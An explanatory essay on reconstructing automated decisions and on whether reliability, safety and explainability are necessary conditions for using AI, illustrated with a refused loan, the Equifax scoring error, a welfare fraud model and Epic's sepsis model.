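# Reliability, Safety and Explainability as Conditions for Acceptable AI, and the Problem of Reconstructing Automated Decisions

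## What an automated decision consists of, and what it means to reconstruct one

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or situation that a computer system produces or largely determines. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sift job applications, and public bodies use them in housing, welfare and immigration cases. Often a person makes the final decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) counts a decision as automated whether the system issues the outcome itself or supplies information that somebody then relies on. This broad definition is more useful because a system's score can determine the outcome even when an employee formally makes the decision.

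Reconstructing a decision means establishing afterwards, from evidence, how it was made. The need usually arises from a dispute, or when an operator discovers that a fault began on a certain date and must work out whom it affected. How hard this is depends on what went into the decision, including much that was in place before anyone applied.

### From raw data to a letter

A lender that wants to automate its decisions on personal loans first has to decide what the system should predict. "Default" might mean a payment 90 days late or a loan that the lender has written off, and the two definitions lead to different models. Such choices are easy to forget later. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of using grade point average as a stand-in for student success, a simplification that somebody chose and that affects every prediction that follows.

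The lender then collects data on past borrowers and turns them into features, the measurable quantities that a model takes as input. For example, it reduces bank statements to a monthly income and a repayment history to a count of missed payments. If a month is blank in the history, somebody decides whether to count it as paid, missed or unknown.

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and the next step, training, is the search for the numbers that best fit past data. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant into a sum z, and converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). For each past borrower, the training program compares p with what the borrower did. A common measure of error is −ln(p) for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid, so a prediction of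 0.23 gives an error of 1.47 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. The program adjusts the weights to make the total error over all past borrowers as small as it can. The weights then stay fixed until somebody retrains the model. Applying the trained model to a new applicant is called inference, and it takes a fraction of a second.

This makes the model a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting to data. If a lender has a written rule refusing everyone under 18, a person put that rule there, can give the reason for it, and can change it by editing a line. The weight on missed payments instead came from the records of past borrowers, and different records would have produced a different weight. Staff can read the weight, but the reason behind it is a statistical regularity. That is not a great obstacle with two features, but a large neural network has millions or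 billions of weights, and reading them one by one would not help a loan officer.

To turn a predicted probability of default into a decision, the lender compares it with a threshold and refuses the loan if the probability is higher. The threshold is a business choice. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a loan repaid in full breaks even at a default probability of 0.20. Written rules may then override the result. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit policy that bars loans to applicants whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45 percent, however low their default probability. A loan officer with the power to reverse the outcome may also review the file.

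Last, the lender tells the applicant the decision. This stage can go wrong on its own. Equifax is a large US credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records and sells reports and scores based on them. In an order against Equifax, the CFPB (2025), the federal regulator of consumer finance, found that the bureau sometimes told recipients in the same automatically generated letter that it had verified a disputed entry as accurate and that it had deleted the entry.

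### A refused loan

In an invented case, an applicant asks this lender for a loan. The model takes two inputs, her monthly income and the number of missed payments a credit bureau reports for her. The bureau reports two missed payments, and the model outputs a default probability of 0.23. The lender refuses the loan because this is above its cut-off of 0.20. With the same income and one missed payment, the output would be 0.17 and she would get the loan.

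If the model is a logistic regression, we can calculate the size of that step from the odds of default. These are 0.17/0.83, or about 0.20, with one missed payment and 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, with two. One more missed payment therefore multiplies the odds by roughly 1.46, which corresponds to a weight of 0.38. The figure of 0.23 describes the group of applicants with her score more than it describes her. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 23 in every 100 of those applicants would default.

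### Four questions about the same refusal

People who ask for "an explanation" of this refusal may want any of four different things.

| Question | An answer for the refused loan | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work in general? | The default probability rises with missed payments and falls with income | The model, its training data and its test results |
| What produced this output? | The second missed payment moved the result from 0.17 to 0.23 | The model that ran and the inputs it received |
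| Was the outcome justified? | The lender's policy and the law permit a refusal on these grounds, or they do not | The applicable rules, and the true facts about the applicant |
| What happened on the day? | The bureau sent a file with two missed payments, the model ran, the lender refused and sent a letter | Logs, stored messages and the accounts of staff |

The applicant can know how the model works in general and still not know what decided her own case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that a model may give income half the total weight across all cases while credit history decides a particular one. Conversely, anyone who can run the model twice, once with two missed payments and once with one, learns what decided this case without learning how the model treats anybody else. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017)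 is based on the idea that an account of one decision need not describe the system's internal logic to be useful to the person affected.

That account holds only for the inputs as the model received them. Suppose the bureau had attached a stranger's missed payment to the applicant's file. The second missed payment would still have moved the output from 0.17 to 0.23, even though she had missed only one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank turns down a mortgage applicant because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, when the real cause might be a clerical error, a wrong formula or outdated data. Whether an explanation exposes the error is partly luck. An applicant who has missed only one payment will notice that something is wrong if she reads "with one missed payment you would have qualified", but not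 if she reads that a higher income would have been enough.

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores and their inputs. The CFPB found that until April 8, the server calculated some date-dependent inputs, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, using a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas then ran on the wrong inputs. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, which made them look like riskier borrowers than they were. An analyst who asked which inputs had pulled down a given score could have got a correct answer and still missed the fault. A lender's log would have looked normal too, since it would have shown the lender receiving a score from the bureau and using it. Equifax has agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the error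 (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*), and the final approval hearing is scheduled for January 22, 2027 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

Some of the events behind the decision may therefore have taken place in another company. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracing the flows of data that lead up to a decision, and its effects, across all the systems and organisations involved. Relevant events can also long predate the day of the decision. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, note that developers usually have no reliable record of when a training example was used or which updates to the model it influenced. They call the ability to reconstruct such use "traceability" and distinguish it from "explainability", the ability to interpret a model's decisions. A lender with perfect logs might be able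 to show every step of the refusal but have no one on staff who could explain why a complex model turns those two inputs into 0.23.

Whether a decision is justified depends on rules and norms. If the applicant did miss two payments, and the lender's lawful policy is to refuse people with that history, a reviewer could find the refusal justified without looking at the model. Another reviewer who had the model and the full log could still doubt that 0.20 is a fair cut-off, or that payments missed during a short illness should count against someone who has paid on time ever since.

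Górski argues that for consumers justification is the better standard. People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired, and in Górski's view a bank owes its customers something similar. This is a persuasive account of what a customer can use, but it is still necessary to find out what the system did, because a sound justification can be unrelated to the cause of a decision. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company might defend this as support for the local economy when the address requirement serves to exclude poorer or minority candidates. Only evidence about the system's design and operation could show the difference.

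The vocabulary in this field is unsettled, which is one reason people confuse the questions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) says that people who ask for an explanation of a decision generally mean the reasons or justifications for it, but defines the term more narrowly, as a description, intelligible to humans, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion. Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the defence of using a model at all, on a whole population. Tajouri and colleagues apply it to single outcomes, and they define an explanation as an account of what factually happened in the process. Their definition covers both how the model works and what happened on the day of the decision, and the Equifax error shows why these should be kept separate. In what follows, an explanation is an account of which inputs and steps led a system to its output, and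 a justification is an account of why an outcome is right by the rules that apply to it. Reconstruction covers both what happened on the day and how the system produced its output. It does not settle whether the outcome was justified, though it often supplies the facts needed to judge that.

A loan officer's involvement complicates this. Huang and Grote set such cases aside for simplicity, but note that a person can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. If the officer refused the loan because of a note about the applicant's job, the second missed payment explains the 0.23 but not the refusal.

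### Who asks, and what they need

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, whether she has grounds to object, and what would get her a loan next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* sets out the same three aims, which call for different information. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which is advice on how to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. "Raise your income and apply again" is recourse, and it assumes the refusal was correct. If the credit bureau has recorded a missed payment that isn't hers, she needs to see that entry. Huang and Grote think the surest protection against such errors is for the lender to check its data with the applicant.

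Technical information about the system is often irrelevant to what the person affected wants to know. Tajouri and colleagues studied admissions to French universities, where a national platform called Parcoursup has matched school-leavers to courses by algorithm since 2018. The platform offers technical assistance, but its users wanted to know, for example, whether it made sense to list a particular course, and they did not regard the help they got as an explanation. Regional authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year. A single university department may get another 500 to 1,000 requests, and it answers many of them with standard text.

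The lender, as operator, has to find and correct faults, so it needs to know how the model behaves in general and which other applicants a fault has affected. According to Górski, banks that work on explainability do so mainly to improve their models and support their own developers. An operator may lack the evidence it needs even for its own purposes. The CFPB found that information about a consumer's earlier disputes with Equifax was scattered across several systems, and that the results of a past dispute "must be reconstructed with limited information."

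An auditor examines many decisions together to find out whether the lender built and ran the system properly. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governed its system, from outcome-based ones, which cover a particular decision. An auditor needs both, because the written procedure may differ from daily practice. For this reason, Cobbe and colleagues insist that operators record what actually happens rather than rely on what their manuals prescribe.

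Courts ask whether a decision was lawful, and sometimes who should pay for harm. English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, is a helpful guide. As Cobbe and colleagues describe it, judges examine how the decision-maker reached the outcome, and mostly leave aside whether it was the best one. They ask whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and whether that information was accurate. A court that took the same approach to the refused loan would want to know why the lender chose missed payments as a factor, what the bureau reported and whether it was true, and what the loan officer did with the 0.23. It would need evidence of what the model received, but could decide the case without understanding how the model's weights produce that number.

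## The case for treating reliability, safety and explainability as necessary conditions

Many regulators, standards bodies and philosophers want an AI system to meet certain conditions before anyone uses it on matters that affect people, even though a court may be able to judge a refused loan without understanding the model behind it. On the strictest version of this view, the system must be reliable, safe and explainable. Each property is necessary, none is sufficient, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another.

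Suppose an assessor scores a system from 0 to 1 on each property, although no such scale exists. If she accepts any system that averages at least 0.7, one with 1.0 for reliability, 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for explainability passes. If she treats the properties as necessary conditions and requires at least 0.5 on each, that system fails, and so does a perfectly explained system that scores 0.1 for reliability. Developers may still trade some accuracy for a simpler model above the minimums, and the minimums may rise with the stakes. Meeting all three conditions may also not be enough, because a reliable, safe and explainable system can still invade people's privacy.

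### How three frameworks word it

The US standards agency, NIST, treats reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthy AI, but not explainability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven groups of characteristics that make a system trustworthy, and it calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition and shows it as the base for the others. It also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and that accurate but opaque systems are undesirable, as are inaccurate but transparent ones. But NIST adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, that trade-offs are usual, and that an organisation may have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability. It leaves the threshold values to human judgment, so both a lender with an accurate but opaque model and the lender's critics could find support in the framework. NIST is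 now revising the framework.

The EU's expert group on AI distinguished traceability from explainability in its 2019 ethics guidelines. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a page from an EU-funded research project, reproduces the group's wording on transparency. Under "traceability", the group wants organisations to document their data, processes and the system's decisions "to the best possible standard", so that they can find out why a decision was wrong. Under "explainability", it wants people to be able to understand and trace decisions. It accepts that developers may have to give up some explainability for accuracy, or the reverse, but mentions no such trade-off for traceability. When a system seriously affects people's lives, the group thinks they should be able to get an explanation suited to their level of expertise.

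The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, also has AI principles. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that these mention "robustness" and "trustworthy AI" without any explicit expectation of basic functionality or performance assessment. The objection is a little harsh, since the principles do state that systems should function appropriately in normal use, but they include no test for this.

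### Why a system has to work, and to fail safely

Raji and colleagues think that most debate about AI ethics skips the question of whether a system works at all. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority ran a pilot of facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100 percent, and went ahead with the programme anyway. The argument for putting performance first runs roughly as follows:

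1. An organisation may impose a system's costs and errors on people only because the system does something useful.
2. If the system does not do its job, there is no benefit to weigh against the costs.
3. Nobody may impose such costs for no benefit.
4. So an organisation may not use a system that does not work, however fair, secure or well explained it is.

Explanations lose much of their value when a system performs poorly. Raji and colleagues point out that telling people how to improve their chances next time helps only if the underlying model works.

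It is hard to define what it means for an AI system to work. Raji and colleagues consider defining it as fitness for the intended use, living up to the vendor's claims, or meeting stakeholders' expectations, and find each definition inadequate. They instead classify failures, using 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021. Some systems had engineering faults, some failed after deployment, and vendors oversold others. The most basic failures involve tasks that no model could perform because the data contain no information about what it is supposed to predict. Models are far more capable now than in 2022, but even a better model cannot perform these tasks. The argument for requiring that a system work is decisive in such cases. Most disputed systems work to some degree, though, and for them the argument shows only that there must be a minimum standard, which somebody then has to set and measure.

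A system can clear that minimum and still be dangerous. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave some patients overdoses of radiation because of software bugs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, lists what else was wrong with it. Its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to respond to them, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from reaching the patient. The argument for a separate safety condition starts from failures of this kind:

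1. Even a system that usually performs correctly will sometimes fail.
2. Those whom a failure harms are often not those who gain from the successes.
3. Good average performance does not entitle anyone to expose a person to more than the accepted risk of harm.
4. So harm needs a limit of its own, which must also hold when the system fails.

Someone who cares only about total benefit would reject the third premise and weigh the overdoses against the cures. Standards bodies do not usually reason this way. NIST uses an international standard's definition of safety, under which systems should not endanger life, health, property or the environment in defined conditions. The definition makes no exception for systems that do well on average.

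### Three arguments for explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a proprietary model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its output, and nobody could tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022) uses their case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a right to explanations from institutions they cannot avoid. The argument rests on an interest in what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes.

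1. People subject to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. They cannot exercise it without knowing the rules and the reasons for them.
3. Institutions can provide this information at a tolerable cost.
4. So institutions owe people such explanations.

Vredenburgh defends the second premise against the objection that it is too strong, because people sometimes contest decisions with much less information. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father used that to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most applicants would not know what to make of a red score and need to hear why the employer thinks the test is relevant.

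Vredenburgh thinks this right requires institutions to give people a high-level account of the rules and free experts to help them use it, but usually not the reasons behind a particular decision. The example is Robodebt, an Australian welfare system that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and so sent false debt notices to many who had seasonal work. Because the fault was in the rule, people could correct mistakes once the method was public, without knowing how the system had handled their own file. But when Equifax's server calculated inputs from the wrong date, the scoring rules were not at fault, so even a consumer who knew them perfectly would have learned nothing about the error.

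The right to explanation also varies with the stakes, so Vredenburgh's argument makes explanation necessary only for some decisions. The right does not apply when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, it rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply. For benefits, more abstract explanations are enough.

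A different argument concerns the people on the other side of the desk. When a bank tells a customer that the system has rejected her application and she asks why, Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, thinks she wants reasons that justify the decision, and that a causal account would not satisfy her. Müller's main subject is privacy, but the discussion contains a principle about responsibility that applies more widely:

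1. People cannot be responsible for what they cannot know.
2. Someone who acts on the output of an opaque system cannot know whether the grounds for it are good.
3. So nobody can take responsibility for the decision.
4. Organisations should not make serious decisions for which nobody can take responsibility.

How much this matters depends on the type of opacity. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the bank could find out the reasons but doesn't tell the customer. An order to disclose would fix this. In the "standard" case, even the developers don't know why the model gives its output. Opacity is "deep" when no expert could ever remove it. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern what a dataset might reveal when combined with other data or analysed with a future method. Because nobody can know this, nobody can guarantee anonymity or give properly informed consent. This is a serious problem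 for privacy but less so for reconstruction, which involves finding out what the system did with a fixed set of inputs, not what else those inputs might reveal.

The first premise is the weak one. To show that ignorance matters, Müller discusses the trial of Oscar Pistorius, the runner who shot his girlfriend through a closed door and claimed he thought she was a burglar. His sentence depended on what he believed, but also on what he should have known. Similarly, a bank that chooses a model it cannot understand may be unable to justify a particular refusal, but it can still be held responsible for using the model.

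Lazar (2022) argues from political authority in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. Governments use AI systems to allocate welfare and inform pre-trial detention decisions, and platforms use them to police speech. Lazar regards these uses as governing, and holds that good results alone cannot make them acceptable.

1. Those who govern must do so by proper procedures and with proper authority, as well as for good ends.
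2. They meet this standard only if members of the community can find out whether they meet it.
3. The community can find out only if those who govern can explain how decisions came about and who made them.
4. So those who govern through AI systems must be able to explain their decisions.

Lazar defends the second premise with an example. A town deputises 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. He may be telling the truth about his appointment, but he cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

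On this view, organisations owe explanations first to the political community and only then to the person affected. They need an audit trail that connects a decision to the people who made it and to those who authorised them. They must be able to explain any decision on demand, but they need not explain every one or give a detailed technical account of the model. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar position more empirically, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful. Accurate systems can lack this legitimacy. Where explaining each decision is infeasible, Abiri would accept published principles for the system, short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have decisions reviewed.

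Lazar's argument is the most convincing of the three for public bodies and large platforms. It less clearly applies to a small lender with many competitors, because such a lender has power over its applicants but hardly governs them.

### The case against requiring explanations

Durán argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm produced it. Under this theory, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm tends to give true outputs. Past success is only part of the evidence for this tendency, and the rest comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and validation against clinical data. Others concern how well the algorithm fits established science and expert knowledge,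 and whether a research community has debated it and replicated its results. Similarly, we trust microscopes because we know that their makers used the laws of optics and that trained scientists can reject a bad observation.

Reliabilism requires more than accuracy. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had evidently found some regularity in the original photos. Durán still denies that the network's outputs justify calling anyone a criminal. Criminality is a social and legal category, and no accepted science connects it with the shape of a mouth. Looking inside the network would have shown which facial features it used, and might have made the result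 seem better founded than it was.

This example shows that explanation is not sufficient, which defenders of the necessity claim already accept. Explanation is unnecessary if people can rightly trust something they cannot explain, and medicine has many such cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century, and lithium for mood disorders for decades, without knowing how either worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If an opaque system detects 950 of 1,000 tumours and an interpretable one detects 900, a rule requiring interpretability would leave 50 more tumours undetected.

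In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report that several authors have suggested that prioritising interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. That may be so, but it does not establish a duty to use only such systems. Blackman (2025), reviewing the debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

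Lazar's better reply is that medicine is unusual. Researchers can test a diagnostic system in trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get well. Other decisions may lack all three features. If a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody can learn whether he would have been. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from the applicant's. This reply limits the medical argument but does not refute it, because the case for requiring an explanation of the model is still weak where independent testing is good and interests align.

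Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that the principle is misdirected because whether a decision needs explaining should depend on the decision and the harm it might do, not on whether a machine made it. A lender should explain refusing a mortgage even if a person made the decision, whereas filtering spam needs no explanation. This seems right, and it fits Vredenburgh's scale of stakes. Robbins also argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we could write them down as rules and do without machine learning. This is less convincing, because a lender can know that it may refuse a loan over missed payments but not over the applicant's neighbourhood, and still need data to find out how much weight to give missed payments.

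Others object that the demand is unfair to machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill sets out their argument in order to oppose it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Its premises are that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and that if this is true, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. The concern about opaque AI would then be mistaken.

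Both premises are open to doubt. Against the first, Lazar points out that an institution can explain its decisions without examining anyone's mind. A loan officer may not know why she really made a decision, but the file can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had, what rationale she gave and whether she had authority to decide. Against the second, if human decisions are just as opaque, perhaps we should demand more of people as well. Vredenburgh says that the right to explanation applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms. A double standard may even be justified. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend one for two kinds of situation. Scale seems to be another reason for one, since a biased loan officer affects her own applicants, while a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores.

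The objection does have force against demands for a full account of a model's inner workings, since no institution has ever had to give such an account of its staff. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that there is no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that a system's explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for its use to be justifiable.

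### What a track record vouches for

Suppose the lender's model gets 95 percent of its decisions right, which means 500 mistakes among 10,000 applicants. An applicant who knows only this should think that her own result is probably correct, and a reliabilist would say that this belief is justified. Huang and Grote explain why it does not settle her complaint. Developers and decision-makers are responsible for providing a track record, which helps to justify using the model on the whole population. When an applicant contests a decision, the burden shifts to her to find the error in her own case, and the 95 percent figure does not help her do that.

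Once she has found some evidence, the figure may no longer apply to her. If the credit bureau attached a stranger's missed payment to her file, the relevant figure is how often the model is right when it receives false data of that kind, which could be far below 95 percent. Reliabilism can accommodate this, since Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local clinicians' judgments.

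A system's track record is a reason to trust one of its decisions only if the system made that decision under the conditions in which it built the record. To check this, someone must know which version of the model ran, what data it received and whether the system was working normally. People who rely on track records need these facts, though they don't need an explanation of the model's weights.

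### Reconstruction without an explanation of the model

This suggests that reconstruction could be necessary even where explanation is not. A full reconstruction includes how the system produced its output, and so runs into the same difficulties as explaining the model. But the factual part, what went in, what ran, what came out and what staff did with it, can stand alone. The argument for requiring it needs fewer contested premises than those for explanation:

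1. Every reliable system makes some mistakes.
2. An organisation that makes serious decisions about people must be able to find and correct its mistakes.
3. It often cannot tell whether a decision was a mistake, or whom else the same fault affected, without knowing what happened.
4. So it must be able to establish what happened.

The medical examples support this argument. A hospital may give a patient lithium without knowing why it works, but it must keep track of which patient received it and at what dose. The double-standard argument has little force here either, since organisations have long kept files on what their staff decide. Nobody can confirm the appointments of Lazar's constables because the town kept no record of them. If it had kept a list, people could confirm the appointments without understanding the selection program.

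The most serious objection is that an organisation could offer anyone who complains a fresh decision instead of an inquiry. This may be better for a refused applicant, because the lender can check her data with her and decide again within days. But it helps only people who complain, and a consumer whose score the Equifax error had lowered might never have known she had reason to. A fresh decision also cannot establish whether the original one was lawful, or undo what a family lost in the meantime. The cost of keeping records and the risk to privacy may outweigh the benefits of being able to investigate minor decisions, but they seem to me justified for a loan, a job or a welfare payment.

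## Measuring whether a system's decisions are correct

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions. A lender that says only that its model is "95 percent accurate" therefore leaves out most of what an applicant or a regulator needs to know. It would also have to say whether it counts as failures only loans that went bad, or also refusals of people who would have repaid. It would have to specify which applicants and loans the figure covers, and show results for applicants and loans of that kind.

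NIST uses an international standard that defines reliability similarly, as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The time interval matters because old results may no longer apply if the lender retrains the model or the credit bureau changes how it reports missed payments. Pan and colleagues would have the lender retest whatever the change affects.

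They also count a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. Few tests are this strict, but the standard suits decisions about people. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a stranger's missed payment has made a mistake, even if the applicant would have defaulted.

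Counts of problems also need to be divided by how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars being tested in California dropped out of autonomous mode. The four companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. For the same reason, a count of upheld complaints against a lender is of little use without the number of decisions it made.

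### Error rates and base rates

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to flag fraudulent claims. The model can miss a fraudulent claim or flag an honest one. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags. A claimant who wants to know how likely a flag is to be correct needs a different measure, precision, which is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent.

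If the agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, and the model has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the results look like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model flags 5,850 claims, of which only 900 are fraudulent, a precision of 15 percent. Honest claims are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fraud does. For a base rate b, a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f, the precision is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, the same model would have a precision of 67 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

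Overall accuracy does not show this. The model is right about 94,950 of the 100,000 claims, so the agency could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

Whether a precision of 15 percent is acceptable depends on what the agency does next. If staff check every flagged file before anything happens, the errors waste some staff time and intrude on some people's privacy. If the agency instead stops payments as soon as the model flags a claim, it cuts off 4,950 honest people to catch 900 dishonest ones.

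The agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold score above which the model flags a claim, but it will then miss more fraud. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent claim a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC compares one fraudulent claim with one honest claim, it does not reflect how rare fraud is, so a model with a high AUC can still have low precision.

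When a model outputs probabilities, they should also be calibrated, which means that they match how often the predicted event happens. To check this, a tester groups similar predictions, for example all those between 0.2 and 0.3, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of people in it who defaulted. The lender from the earlier example refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 0.20, because that is where it breaks even. If people with a predicted probability of 0.15 default a quarter of the time, the lender loses money on loans it approves.

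A calibrated model may be useless for choosing between applicants. If 10 percent of borrowers default and the model outputs 0.10 for everyone, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for ranking them. Halving all of a good model's probabilities would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on how applicants are ranked. A lender needs both calibration and good ranking, but can check them only on the applicants it accepted.

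### Leakage

Developers usually set aside part of their data as a test set, train the model on the rest, and report how well it does on the test set. The result overstates the model's performance if information from the test set, or information that won't be available when real decisions are made, gets into the model. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this problem, called leakage, to giving away the answers before an exam.

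Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort the causes of leakage into three main categories, any of which could affect a lender. The lender might fail to separate the training and test data properly, for instance by filling in missing incomes with an average calculated over both. It might include a feature the model should not use, such as the number of calls a borrower received from the collections department. This would predict default almost perfectly on old files, but new applicants have not yet received any such calls. Or it might test the model on a different group from the one its claim is about, such as existing customers when it means to lend to new ones.

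In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan reported leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers across 30 fields. These figures can't show how common leakage is across science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The share of faulty papers also varies widely between reviews. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers in law, and another found them in 11 of 58 in software engineering.

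Correcting data leakage can remove the apparent advantage of a complex model. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers that claimed machine learning could predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. After they fixed the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A hospital or welfare agency that buys a system based on the vendor's test results faces a similar problem, unless it can inspect the data and code or run its own test.

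### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic, which supplies electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies with a total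 cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, which supports the lower figure.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code is a proxy target, an easily measured stand-in for what doctors care about, and a model can predict it well while predicting the illness badly. The lender faces the same problem when it chooses between "90 days late" and "written off" as its definition of default.

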